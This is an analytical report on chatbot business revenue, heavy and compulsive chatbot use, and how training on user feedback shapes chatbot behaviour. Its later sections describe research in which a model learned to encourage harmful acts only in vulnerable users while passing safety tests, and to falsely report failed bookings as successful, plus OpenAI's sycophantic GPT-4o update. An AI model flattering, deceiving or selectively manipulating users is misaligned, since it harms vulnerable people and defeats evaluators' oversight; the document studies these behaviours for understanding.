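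How much a business spends on AI depends on more than its size. TechInformed reports that the median firm in Ramp's top 1% spent $7,401 a month on AI per employee, compared with $12 at the median firm that uses AI. A ten-person start-up whose product answers questions for a million people will have a very large AI bill per employee, even if its staff rarely use chatbots. Most of the top 1% are AI start-ups and technology companies, according to *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*, an article in The AI Corner newsletter.

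These firms can also cut back. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the top 1%'s spending per employee fell 9.7% in August 2026. It suggests that summer holidays and price cuts contributed, and that some companies now steer staff to cheaper models by default.

Ramp's figures come from payments by more than 70,000 businesses, not from OpenAI's or Anthropic's accounts, and they exclude firms that pay in other ways. Ramp also warns that its estimates for the top 1% are volatile because the group is small.

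OpenAI reports that more than 9,000 organisations have each used over 10 billion tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure use), and that nearly 200 have used over a trillion. These counts don't show how concentrated use is, though PYMNTS treats them as a sign that it is widely spread. The top 200 would account for at least 69% of the group's tokens if the other 8,800 organisations each used close to 10 billion, but might account for as little as 2% if nearly all of the others used close to a trillion.

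Business revenue can still include money that comes indirectly from compulsive users. A companion app that pays to use OpenAI's model would count as one business customer, however many of the app's users were compulsive. Ramp's 80% figure does not separate such apps from coding tools.

The split between business and individual revenue limits how much a company could earn directly from compulsive users. PYMNTS cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from other companies' software using its models. If that is right, individual Claude subscribers supply at most a fifth of revenue, and compulsive users supply only part of that fifth.

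This split also makes average revenue per user hard to interpret. In PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms*, the marketing professor Stefano Pontoni estimates that Claude earns about 40 times as much per user as Google's Gemini. Claude's main customers are developers and professional teams, so we can infer little from the gap about what either company earns from compulsive users.

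### Concentration among companion apps

The analytics firm Appfigures found 337 companion apps that were earning money in 2025, and the top 10% of them, about 34 apps, took 89% of the category's revenue, according to BusinessGhana (2025). This figure measures how revenue is divided among apps, so it doesn't show whether a small share of users supplied most of it.

Suppose two companion apps each charge a flat $10 a month, and one has 900 subscribers while the other has 100. The larger app takes 90% of the revenue, yet every customer pays the same amount. Conversely, a hundred apps of equal size could each depend on a few heavy spenders.

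Appfigures also estimated that people had spent $221 million on companion apps by July 2025, across 220 million downloads. The average of about a dollar per download would be the same whether everyone spent a dollar or one person in a hundred spent $100. These totals exclude advertising, which brings in most of the revenue of an app like MiniMax's.

### How much can ChatGPT's biggest spenders supply?

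OpenAI announced in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The total includes business plans, but OpenAI has not said how many. February's total of 50 million counted only consumers, so the number of individuals who pay has not necessarily doubled (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*).

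The share of users who pay has probably risen. Where's Your Ed At, a commentator's site, estimates that it was about 6% in early 2026, up from 2.6% a year earlier, and suggests that the cheap Go plan explains the increase.

Since most users pay nothing, a small minority supplies all of ChatGPT's subscription revenue. Within that minority, flat prices limit how unequal spending can be. At the American prices given earlier, an individual pays between $8 and $200 a month. Revenue would be most concentrated if one subscriber in a hundred paid $200 and the other 99 paid $8, in which case the top 1% would supply:

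$200 / ($200 + 99 × $8) = 20%

Many subscribers pay $20, so the true share is smaller. If half of the other 99 paid $20, the top 1% would supply about 13% of revenue. By comparison, the 1% of gamblers who lost the most at the British Columbia online casino accounted for 24% of a month's losses.

The limit applies to a single month at American prices, and the top 1% could supply more over a year. It also excludes advertising and any extra credits people buy.

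Use may be much more unequal than spending, and counts of subscribers can't show how much of it comes from ChatGPT's heaviest users.

OpenAI's revenue may come to depend less on the $20 plan. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that people paying that price supplied most of the company's revenue for three years, but OpenAI forecast a large shift to the $8 plan, which carries advertisements. Its consumer business would then look more like MiniMax's, which combines small payments with advertising.

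### The accounts of a companion app

MiniMax's companion app, called Talkie internationally and Xingye in China, lets people talk to virtual characters. MiniMax published a breakdown of the app's revenue in the document for its Hong Kong stock market listing.

| Source of revenue | January–September 2024 | Full year 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $9.90 million (73%) | $14.60 million (75%) | $11.19 million (60%) |
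| Subscriptions | $2.92 million (22%) | $3.96 million (20%) | $6.60 million (35%) |
| In-app top-ups | $0.71 million (5%) | $0.90 million (5%) | $0.96 million (5%) |
| Total | $13.53 million | $19.46 million | $18.75 million |

Advertising is the largest source of revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, advertising revenue rose by 13% from the same period in 2024, while subscription revenue more than doubled.

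In 2024, KrASIA wrote that Talkie relied mainly on subscriptions and in-app purchases, but advertising supplied three-quarters of its revenue that year. KrASIA also quoted a Talkie manager's claim that 80% of people who used the app for a week went on to pay. Only about 586,000 people paid at any time in 2024, so the claim would mean that roughly 730,000 people used the app for a week, although it had almost 15 million users in an average month.

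#### The most that heavy spenders could have paid

Top-ups are the part of Talkie's revenue most like spending in a game or casino, because a user can keep buying more. KrASIA describes a gacha system in which users pay for cards of their companions. Talkie earned only $958,000 from all its users' top-ups in nine months. The highest spender in Zendle and colleagues' records of mobile games paid more than twice that, over a period about twice as long.

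Talkie has so far not moved towards the metered pricing that DellaVigna and Malmendier's theory predicts. Top-ups have stayed at about 5% of its revenue while subscriptions have grown.

The number of payers limits how much the heaviest spenders can have paid for subscriptions and top-ups combined. MiniMax counted 1.39 million people who paid at least once in the first nine months of 2025, and they supplied $7.56 million, or about $5.40 each. Even if the top 1% of them, about 13,900 people, had supplied all of it, their average would have been:

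$7.56 million / 13,900 = about $544

The true average must be lower, because the other 99% paid something too. If the top 1% paid 38% of the total, as in the most concentrated type of mobile game, they would have averaged about $207. In those games the top 1% averaged $1,700, though over more than twice as many months. A few Talkie users may still have spent thousands of dollars, since an average doesn't show the highest amounts.

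Revenue grew because the number of paying users almost tripled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. The average payment fell from about $7.40 to $5.40.

#### Six cents a month from advertising

With about 20 million monthly users in 2025, Talkie earned roughly 6 cents per user per month from advertising. Meta earned about $3.30 per user per month in 2022.

Someone who saw a hundred times as many advertisements as the average Talkie user would therefore bring in about $6 a month, too little for any company to offer the free bonuses and personal managers that casinos give heavy gamblers. Talkie's revenue resembles social media's more than a casino's, because most of it comes from a very large number of people who each give a small amount of attention. MiniMax gains more from a feature that adds a few minutes to millions of people's use than from pursuing any one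 heavy user.

Heavy users as a group could still supply a large share of the advertising revenue. By September 2025, people had installed the app on 147 million devices, but only about 20 million were active in an average month. Many people evidently try it and leave. Others may open it only once or twice a month, and if so, a much smaller group who talk for hours would see most of the advertisements. Monthly averages do not show whether this is the case.

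### Is there any profit in a companion user?

In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer products had a gross margin of 4.7%, meaning the company kept less than 5 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of providing them. Across the company, inference made up more than 90% of direct costs, and most of the rest was commission to app stores and other distributors. The margin excludes research and marketing, and the company's total losses far exceeded its revenue.

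MiniMax earned a gross margin of 69.4% on its business customers, much higher than on its consumer products. Consumer products supplied 71% of revenue but only 14% of gross profit, so the company could have lost many of its companion users without losing much profit, at least in the short run.

Talkie's own margin in 2025 may have been higher or lower than 4.7%, because that figure also covers Hailuo AI, a video generator that earned almost as much. The figure for the first nine months of 2024 is clearer, because Talkie/Xingye supplied all of MiniMax's consumer revenue then. The gross margin on consumer products was −23.5%, meaning MiniMax spent about $1.24 on them for every dollar they earned, though some of that spending may have gone to products that did not yet earn anything.

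Unlike a social media company, MiniMax probably lost money on an extra minute of Talkie use in 2024. Its loss on consumer products shrank to 8.1% of revenue that year and became a small profit in 2025, as inference grew more efficient. MiniMax may therefore have gained a financial reason to encourage longer conversations only fairly recently, though an average margin can't show whether its heaviest users are profitable.

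MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from its consumer products doubled year over year to $42.6 million. The company attributes the growth partly to "higher user engagement" and a greater willingness to pay. This is direct evidence that MiniMax sees a link between use of its products and revenue, though it names Hailuo AI, not Talkie, as a driver of the growth. Revenue from business customers grew eightfold over the same period, which cut the consumer share of MiniMax's revenue from 70% to 37%.

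### Would other companion apps look the same?

Talkie is one app, and its revenue may be unusually spread out. A companion app without ads has to get all its money from users, so its heaviest spenders could account for a much larger share of its revenue.

Adult role-play apps are the most likely to differ. Many advertisers avoid sexual material, so these apps would tend to rely more on subscriptions and credits. In 2024 an investor told KrASIA that adult content was the most profitable use of AI at the time, while MiniMax's staff described making Talkie's characters more restrained on suggestive topics. An adult app that sells credits could depend on a few people spending hundreds of dollars a month, and Talkie's accounts contain no evidence against this.

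## Who are the heaviest chatbot users, and does their use harm them?

People who spend the most time with chatbots tend to depend on them more and to see less of other people. Researchers don't yet know how much of this the chatbots cause, and many heavy users show few signs of trouble. None of the studies below links harm to what people pay for chatbots. The British follow-up survey did find such a link for gamblers.

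### What heavy voice users say to ChatGPT

OpenAI has the fullest records of how people use ChatGPT, and it examined some of them with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. To protect users' privacy, they used a language model instead of human readers to answer up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

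The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT and hear it reply. From late 2024, they repeatedly added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages that day to a group of "power users" and kept tracking them. Emotional signs were generally more common among power users than in a random sample of voice users, and some were more than twice as common.

A minority of the power users accounted for much of this. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most showed a typical sign of emotional involvement in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The 10% who showed it most often did so regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Heavy voice users are therefore more likely than light ones to be emotionally involved with ChatGPT, but most are not.

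Over three months, the signs mostly held steady or became less frequent, but a small group of people showed them more and more often. No one can tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement, caused the increase.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 1,743 power users and 2,333 other voice users, and the two groups' answers differed only slightly. Power users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. They were also a little more likely to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Some ChatGPT users later protested when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. The survey may have missed many of the heaviest voice users, because it was optional and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode had started as a phone feature.

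Emotional content is also a poor measure of harm, since a person who asks for comfort after a bad day may be better off. The team selected power users by their voice messages, so a programmer who types to ChatGPT all day would not have counted as one.

### A month-long trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a 28-day trial that the same collaboration ran. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

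| Outcome | Scale | What a high score means | Score among people who spent more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling isolated | Higher |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends | Lower |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress at being apart from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | Higher |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences | Higher |

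The tenth of participants who spent the most time with the chatbot socialised less by the end of the study, and their scores for emotional dependence and problematic use rose. All three changes were statistically significant. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so the last column of the table shows only that heavy use is correlated with these problems.

Few participants used ChatGPT heavily by ordinary standards. The average across all participants was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, or just over three hours a week. By contrast, the teenager on Reddit reported 89 hours of screen time a week. After the first week, the average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, close to the minimum of 1. The researchers reported average scores rather than the number of people above a threshold, so we can't tell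 how many of the top tenth used ChatGPT compulsively.

In the randomised comparisons, a chatbot's manner affected how long people used it. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 minutes for those assigned the neutral voice and 4.4 for those assigned text.

The effects on wellbeing are harder to interpret. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though this advantage shrank among heavier users. But the voices also made people spend longer, so comparing people with equal time leaves out part of their effect.

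People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose their topics. Dependence rose more steeply with time among people who discussed impersonal topics. A company that looked only for emotional conversations could miss dependent users whose conversations are mostly practical.

### Does heavy use cause loneliness, or the reverse?

Phang and colleagues found that most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text across about 399,000 ordinary conversations. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, voice conversations were no more emotional than text ones. People who want an emotional conversation seem to choose voice. Lonely people might choose long conversations in the same way, so a link between the two wouldn't show that long conversations cause loneliness.

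The trial offers some support for an effect in both directions. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more saw their socialising decline more (−0.22). Something else could explain the second link, such as a break-up during the month that left someone with fewer friends and more free evenings. Both links are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it, because everyone used it.

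In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI websites.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Companionship can't fully explain the difference, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical purposes. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The ban had no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing.

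People who used AI for longer each day did not have a larger drop in loneliness than lighter users when they gave it up. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT makes its heaviest users lonelier than everyone else. The drop was larger among people with older accounts.

The result may not apply to the most extreme users. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. They also estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real difference. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), though the result remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

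### Can companion chatbots relieve loneliness?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot. The researchers compared a single chatbot session with doing nothing, talking to a person and watching online videos, and then tested chatbot use over seven days. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but relief after each conversation could also be what brings a person back every night, so it doesn't rule out compulsive use.

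A longer trial found no such benefit. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

This is reassuring about the average person, but the trial was too small to show much about a vulnerable minority. About 3% of people in Facebook's 2019 study had problematic use. If a similar share of people are prone to compulsive use, the companion group would have contained about three of them.

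In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with people makes them more attached to it. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

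At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also associate with addiction. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

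People were randomly assigned to each version, so we can be fairly confident that warmth caused the extra attachment. But feeling sad at the end of a short conversation is very different from compulsive use. The warmest version was less appealing and produced less attachment than a moderately warm one.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Few studies have followed real companion users for that long. People who had used the app more intensively at the start had nearly twice the odds of still using it. This gives some support to the earlier assumption, made about the invented $20 subscription, that heavy users stay longer. But people who keep using an app don't necessarily keep paying for it, and people who had used the chatbot mainly for companionship were no more likely than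 others to stay.

People who were still heavily engaged after a year spent slightly less time with others in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. Intensive use at the start did not predict lower wellbeing unless it continued. Since Zhang and colleagues measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, unhappiness may have kept people using the chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey, so it may have missed those whose lives had changed the most, for better or worse.

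### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations show signs of serious problems. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The last column shows the same percentages applied to today's 1.2 billion weekly users, though the rates may have changed.

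| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People, at today's user numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Many of these people would be in distress even if ChatGPT did not exist, so the first two rows don't measure harm that it caused.

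OpenAI warns that its estimates could change significantly, partly because rare problems are hard to count. If 0.05% of users were unhealthily attached, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the measured rate would be 0.15%, and two-thirds of the flagged users would have been flagged by mistake.

The estimates can also miss compulsive users, such as a teenager who role-plays until four in the morning but never writes anything that shows attachment to ChatGPT. Facebook's researchers found a much higher rate, 3.1%, by asking people about harm and loss of control. The two figures measure such different things that comparing them can't show which product has more compulsive users.

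These figures also don't show whether the people in distress are heavy users. OpenAI found signs of attachment in 0.03% of messages, but that figure doesn't count the other messages those people sent. They could account for far more than 0.03% of ChatGPT's use, or only slightly more.

### What people mean by chatbot addiction

Any count of compulsive users depends on how compulsive use is defined. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, whom Shen and colleagues cite, based their doubts about "ChatGPT addiction" on a 2025 review of earlier research.

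The dispute is partly about which questionnaires measure compulsive use. The problematic-use scale in the 28-day trial comes close to the definition of compulsive use, because its questions cover loss of control and bad consequences. The emotional-dependence scale does not, since a person can feel they need a chatbot without wanting to use it less.

Researchers who borrow criteria from other disorders might also count some enthusiastic chatbot users as addicts. The main American psychiatric manual lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, and a person must meet five for a diagnosis. Someone could qualify through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and lying about their hours, with no damage to work or relationships.

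Shen and colleagues studied people who already thought they had a problem with chatbot use. They analyzed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums, posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and identified three types of addiction.

| Type | Entries | What people describe |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Becoming absorbed in invented worlds and characters, and often preferring them to real life |
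| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Becoming attached to a chatbot as if it were a real partner, friend or relative |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asking question after question, at the expense of responsibilities or wellbeing |

The other 110 entries did not clearly fit a type. Role-play was the largest group, so a study limited to romance or friendship would miss many of these people. The smallest group shows that compulsive use isn't confined to companion apps. Some of its members told themselves they were being productive, and their records could look much like a programmer's or a student's.

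The types may also need different remedies. Among role-players who tried a substitute, such as writing stories or taking up a hobby, 18 of 19 said it helped. Spending more time with real people helped all four companion users who tried it but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that loneliness explains only some compulsive use.

Everyone in the study described themselves as addicted, so it can't show how common addiction is or whether heavy users are more prone to it. Reddit users differ from other people, and Shen and colleagues could not verify what they wrote. Role-play may have ranked first because many of the people quoted used Character.AI, which is built around fictional characters. The posts do describe damage to schoolwork and attention span, which is some of the evidence of impaired lives that the critics found lacking, at least for a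 few individuals.

### Are vulnerable people over-represented?

Using AI for company is too common to be a sign of vulnerability in itself. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants before the trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have done so, but the survey does not show how many of these heavy users were isolated or unwell.

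Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI companions. Half of these users said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. The rate of use was similar across race, sex and education, according to *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* (Kim, 2026), a Korean news report on the survey. But these traits are poor guides to loneliness or mental illness, so the survey leaves open whether vulnerable people use chatbots more.

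*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22. In the survey, 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the roughly 7% without one had an AI companion, at least 79% of the young people with AI companions would still have a strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

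Among American teenagers, low household income may matter more for companion apps than for chatbots in general. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 and found that 14% of those from lower- and middle-income households used Character.AI, a higher share than among those from richer homes, as reported in *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025). ChatGPT was more popular in higher-income households. These figures include anyone who used each chatbot, however lightly. Across all chatbots, 4% of teenagers said they used them almost constantly.

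In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Past use of companion apps may be a better warning sign than income. In the 28-day trial, people who had used apps such as Character.AI before finished with higher scores for dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores. These people may have formed habits on those apps that they carried over to ChatGPT, or they may have been more prone to attachment in the first place.

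### What would settle the second premise

The evidence supports a weak version of premise 2. Heavy users are more likely than light users to seek company from AI, and in the trial the heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less. These studies don't show what share of the top 1% or 10% use a chatbot compulsively. Researchers have estimated how much more common gambling problems are among the heaviest spenders, but nobody can calculate that ratio for chatbots from these studies.

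A chatbot company could get much closer to an answer by surveying random samples of its heaviest tenth of users and of everyone else. It would ask whether they had tried to cut back and failed, or had suffered because of their use, and match the answers with its logs. If the true rates were 10% among the heaviest users and 3% among the rest, a thousand replies from each group would give estimates of about 8% to 12% and 2% to 4%, which is precise enough to show a difference.

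The heaviest users may not be the most profitable, so the company would also need to repeat the comparison with people ranked by what they pay or by the advertising revenue they bring in. It should do this separately for companion apps and general chatbots. People ashamed of their use might not reply, so it would also need to check whether people who replied had similar patterns of use to people who didn't.

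Such a survey would show whether compulsive use is more common among the heaviest users, but not whether the chatbot caused it. To test that, researchers could pay randomly chosen heavy users to cut back for several months and see whether their sleep, work and relationships improved. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that people will accept such an offer, at least for two weeks.

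## Can a company cultivate compulsive use without intending to?

A company can encourage compulsive use without anyone planning it if it keeps choosing whichever version of its chatbot people like best or come back to most. This choice can happen automatically during training, or staff can make it when they compare finished versions. Some companion apps also respond to a user's goodbye in ways that seem meant to keep the conversation going, though these responses may not be deliberate either.

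### Training on what users like

Chatbot companies have traditionally trained their models on the judgements of paid reviewers. Users' own reactions cost nothing to collect and show what customers like, so companies have a commercial reason to train on them as well. In its simplest form, the process has four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to many users.
2. Some of them press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
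3. Training adjusts the model so that replies like the ones users approved of become more likely, and replies like the ones they disliked become less likely.
4. The company puts the adjusted model in front of users and repeats the process.

Reinforcement learning from user feedback trains a model on ratings from its users. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply at the time, but the reply may still have been bad for them. Paid reviewers make mistakes too, but a model normally has no information about the reviewer who will rate it. A user's messages, however, may reveal that the person is lonely or easily persuaded, so training can teach the model to treat that person differently from other users.

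#### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user feedback would lead it to manipulate users. They started with a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to go ahead.

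Few real populations would consist entirely of such people, so the researchers then divided the users into two groups. Most were independent and did not reward harmful encouragement. The rest, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, did reward it. Even when this vulnerable group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

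Some invented approval rates show why training arrives at this behaviour:

| The chatbot's behaviour | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Approval from other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users' harmful wishes | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only vulnerable users raises the average by one percentage point. This would look to the company like a small improvement in customer satisfaction.

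Averages also hide the harm. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the chatbot encouraged 80% of them, and nobody else, to do something harmful, the rate across all users would be 1.6%. A standard safety test might show no change, because its questions may not contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) and one of toxic language.

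The first of their two main remedies was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour fell only a little. Its scores on the safety tests improved, however, so a company relying on them would have been falsely reassured.

The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot booked tickets and the booking system failed. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk them out of the trip, which is harder for a filter to recognise as manipulation.

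This early result is limited because the researchers invented the users and decided what each group would reward. Each therapy conversation also contained only one reply, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would use the chatbot more. However, larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour too, so the result was not unique to one small model.

#### What happened with real users' feedback

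*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar training by Meta researchers on a real product, Meta AI, whose users can react to replies with a heart. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions, along with measures of helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week, so the chatbot was trained partly on a proxy for customer retention.

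In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them, or roughly 1.3 per thousand replies instead of 1.0. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where emotional attachment is most likely. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and its score for helpfulness fell by 16%.

But the same training made the chatbot more likely to end conversations. It said "bye" four times as often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, because people often give a heart as they leave. A company can choose a target because it predicts retention and still get a chatbot that encourages people to leave. The live test counted hearts, not hours or return visits, so it doesn't show whether people used Meta AI more.

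Anthropic has found that users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs had above-average approval.

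They also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to rate replies by whether they were helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes gave a higher rating to the reply with the greater potential for harm. So the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated exists in at least a small share of real conversations. The study doesn't show that training on such feedback made Claude target anyone.

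Rewarding long conversations could be riskier than rewarding hearts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of people who had frequent, long conversations with chatbots, in some cases tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This may be because people who were already absorbed were more likely to turn to romance. But a model trained to predict long conversations from such records would give romantic replies high scores whether or not they caused the extra length, and a company that trained its chatbot on those scores would make it more romantic.

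It is uncertain how much sycophancy comes from users' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and as doing little to separate the effect of people's ratings from that of the training method. Some companies also use language models as judges, which avoids relying on users' moods, but these judges need instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests whether well-meaning instructions can encourage sycophancy, but does not claim they always do.

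### Testing products on users: the GPT-4o episode

Before releasing a new version, companies usually run an A/B test, in which they randomly give users different versions and compare the results. Many of the results are engagement metrics, which measure how much or how often people use a product. If one version happens to produce more compulsive use, it may also have the best engagement metrics, and the company could choose it without ever setting out to design a more compulsive chatbot.

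OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became ChatGPT's default model. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), attributed much of the model's popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies. ChatGPT offered users these choices millions of times a day. According to extracts posted by ziyunli, early versions trained heavily this way improved little in science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

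#### The April 2025 update

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at the company. When OpenAI tested several candidates for a GPT-4o update, users preferred the replies of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

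The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH update did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's other evaluations looked good, none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. The company released it on 24 and 25 April.

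Users complained immediately that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began rolling back the update the next day. It later said the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had not intended to make its model sycophantic. Fortune pointed out that the company's published rules already barred its models from flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. OpenAI's provisional explanation was that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that it had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

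The withdrawal didn't solve the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, one of the last couple of updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters' cases aren't enough to determine how often this happened or how much ChatGPT contributed, and a crisis is not the same as compulsive use.

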